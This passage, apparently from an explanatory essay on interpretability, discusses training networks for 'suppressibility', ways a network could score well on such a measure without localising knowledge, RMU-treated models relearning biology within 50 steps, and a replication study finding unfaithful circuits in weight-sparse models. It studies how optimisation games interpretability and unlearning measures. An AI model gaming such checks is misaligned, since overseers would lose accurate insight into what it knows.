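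A layout that looks like the cortex does not establish that lesioning one patch would remove its function. The spatial loss favours similar neighbours, which tends to produce several units with the same role, and a second cluster can still form elsewhere in the sheet or in another layer. Area MT also contains well-ordered columns that a monkey's decisions do not depend on. To test the layout, experimenters would have to ablate and stimulate patches of the sheet, compare the effects with those from scattered sets of the same number of units, and retrain the network after the ablation.

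### Training for suppressibility

Pope proposed training a network to score well on suppressibility, the average relative fall in the probability of the right answer when someone suppresses the neurons that seem most responsible for it. The method uses gradients to find these neurons, so training can adjust the weights to raise the score, just as it does to reduce errors. Since backups elsewhere in the network lower the score, training would favor keeping each fact in the neurons that the method finds.

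A network could also score highly by being fragile. If it passed every answer through one neuron with a constant output, the method would select that neuron for every question, and suppressing it would erase every answer. The score would be close to its maximum of 1 even though nobody had learned where any fact was. Subtracting the average damage to unrelated answers would penalise this, but the adjusted score would still miss knowledge that the network can't currently express but could recover with little training. This has happened with RMU, where treated models performed badly on biology but relearned it in 50 steps.

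Pope foresaw that a network might score well on the measure without having the property it was meant to capture, and wanted independent measures as a check. Something similar has happened with circuit size in weight-sparse models. A replication study, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that these models have smaller circuits, but found that the search for small circuits could also produce circuits that do things the model doesn't do. In one test, the circuit had to output "is" instead of "he" after a male name, and "when" instead of "she" after a female name. A circuit of about 30 components did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about ten components for the real task of choosing the pronoun.

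In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Many of the circuits used the second method and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time on those sentences, so it could not have relied on that method.

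According to the study, the problem came from the search procedure, not from sparse training. The search could only choose which parts of a fixed network to keep, whereas training for suppressibility would also let the optimiser change the network, giving it more ways to satisfy the measure. Relearning speed is a useful check because Shilov and colleagues did not train their model to relearn slowly. It would no longer be an independent check if developers trained for it.
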